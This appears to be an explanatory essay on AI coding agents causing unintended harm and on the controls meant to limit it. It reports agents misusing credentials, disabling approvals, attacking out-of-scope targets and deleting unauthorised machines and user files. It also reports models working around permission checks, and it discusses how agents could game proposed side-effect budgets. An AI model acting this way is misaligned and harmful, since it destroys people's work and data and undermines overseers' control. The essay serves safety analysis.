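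The remaining failures often involved access. While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another task, it gave a recurring helper every available permission and turned off approval for each action. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer flags overall.

The UK AI Security Institute found more serious behaviour in simulated security exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how Astra would behave in a real one.

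### Setbacks between models

In an earlier simulation of its own coding work, OpenAI found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

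Customers reported similar accidents. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), the entrepreneur Matt Shumer reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. According to the article, all the reported deletions happened with full access and no sandbox. OpenAI's head of Codex also connected the file deletions to these settings, according to nocode.tech. This supports the use of outside controls, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published how many people used each setting.

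Anthropic's models have had similar lapses. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. If that is right, more knowledge of the rules would not have prevented the actions. Mythos 5.1, released in September, was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, it still worked around broken permission checks or started other agents with the checks turned off.

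### Combinations that researchers have tested

In the office tasks, the confirmation policy more than halved Sol's rate of unintended outcomes but lowered Astra's by only 0.4 percentage points. The policy may add little once training has made a model careful, or Astra's remaining failures may be ones it doesn't recognise as needing confirmation. Like any written instruction, the policy can't stop a model that ignores it. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reports that additional confirmation and automated review improved the results of both models.

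OpenAI used a similar mixture after the file deletions. 0dev reports that the company gave Codex new instructions, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletion commands and did more reinforcement learning.

POLAR and STRATUS also combine a graded score with an outside control. POLAR had mixed results on customer-service tasks, which shows that adding a measure of impact does not necessarily improve an agent's work. STRATUS did better in its own tests.

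### Side-effect budgets and predicted changes

A side-effect budget would limit the total impact of a task. A program outside the agent would assign points to each action, subtract them from the task's budget and require a person's approval for any action that would exceed the remaining points. For example, changing a setting might use 1 point, restarting a service 5, a recoverable deletion 10 and an irreversible one 100. If the PocketOS agent had started its staging task with 20 points, the program would have stopped the deletion, provided its rules reflected that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately.

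The budget could also catch small changes that would each pass on their own. If all the agents working on a system shared a budget, it would cover their combined effects too. But somebody would have to decide how many points each change uses, which again means deciding which changes matter. An agent could also split its work into several tasks to get several budgets. And it would have no reason to use fewer points than it was given unless its training rewarded it for leaving some unused.

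Another possible control is to check an agent's predictions before it acts. The agent would list every resource it expected to change, and a program would stop the action if the list differed from the hosting provider's preview. The PocketOS agent would have listed a staging volume, while an accurate preview would have shown a live one. This check could catch an agent's mistaken beliefs, which an impact penalty does not do.

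The comparison would miss harm that the agent predicted correctly, such as deleting logs that somebody still needs. It could also produce many false alarms, because installing one software package can change hundreds of files. If no preview is available, the program could compare the lists after the change reaches one server, but that would be too late to save a deleted database.

Both ideas are still proposals for coding agents, and no published trials show how well they work. Caper comes closest to the second idea because it reports a command's actual changes, but it doesn't compare them with a prediction from the agent.

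### The case for relying on one approach

The best argument for relying on training is that its effects stay with the model wherever it is used. A person using an agent on a home computer has no release pipeline and may have turned off the sandbox, as many users do. Only the agent's own judgement can then prevent a vague request from leading to a deleted folder. Good judgement also protects against harms that nobody thought to monitor, and it avoids the delays and refusals that lead people to remove restrictions. If models keep improving as they did between Sol and Astra, their accidents might eventually become rare enough that the restrictions cause more trouble than they prevent.

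That point still seems some way off for a company's live systems. At Astra's rate, a company whose agents carried out 10,000 tasks a week could expect about six severe flags a week. OpenAI warns that its internal results may not apply to other users, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

One reason to rely on a pipeline is that its limits don't change when the company switches to a new model. Engineers can test a permission by attempting the forbidden action, but they can't practically run a model enough times to prove that it will never attempt that action. The pipeline's limits also apply to employees and ordinary programs. A rule against removing a service's last address would probably have prevented the AWS outage of October 2025, while a penalty on language models would not have helped.
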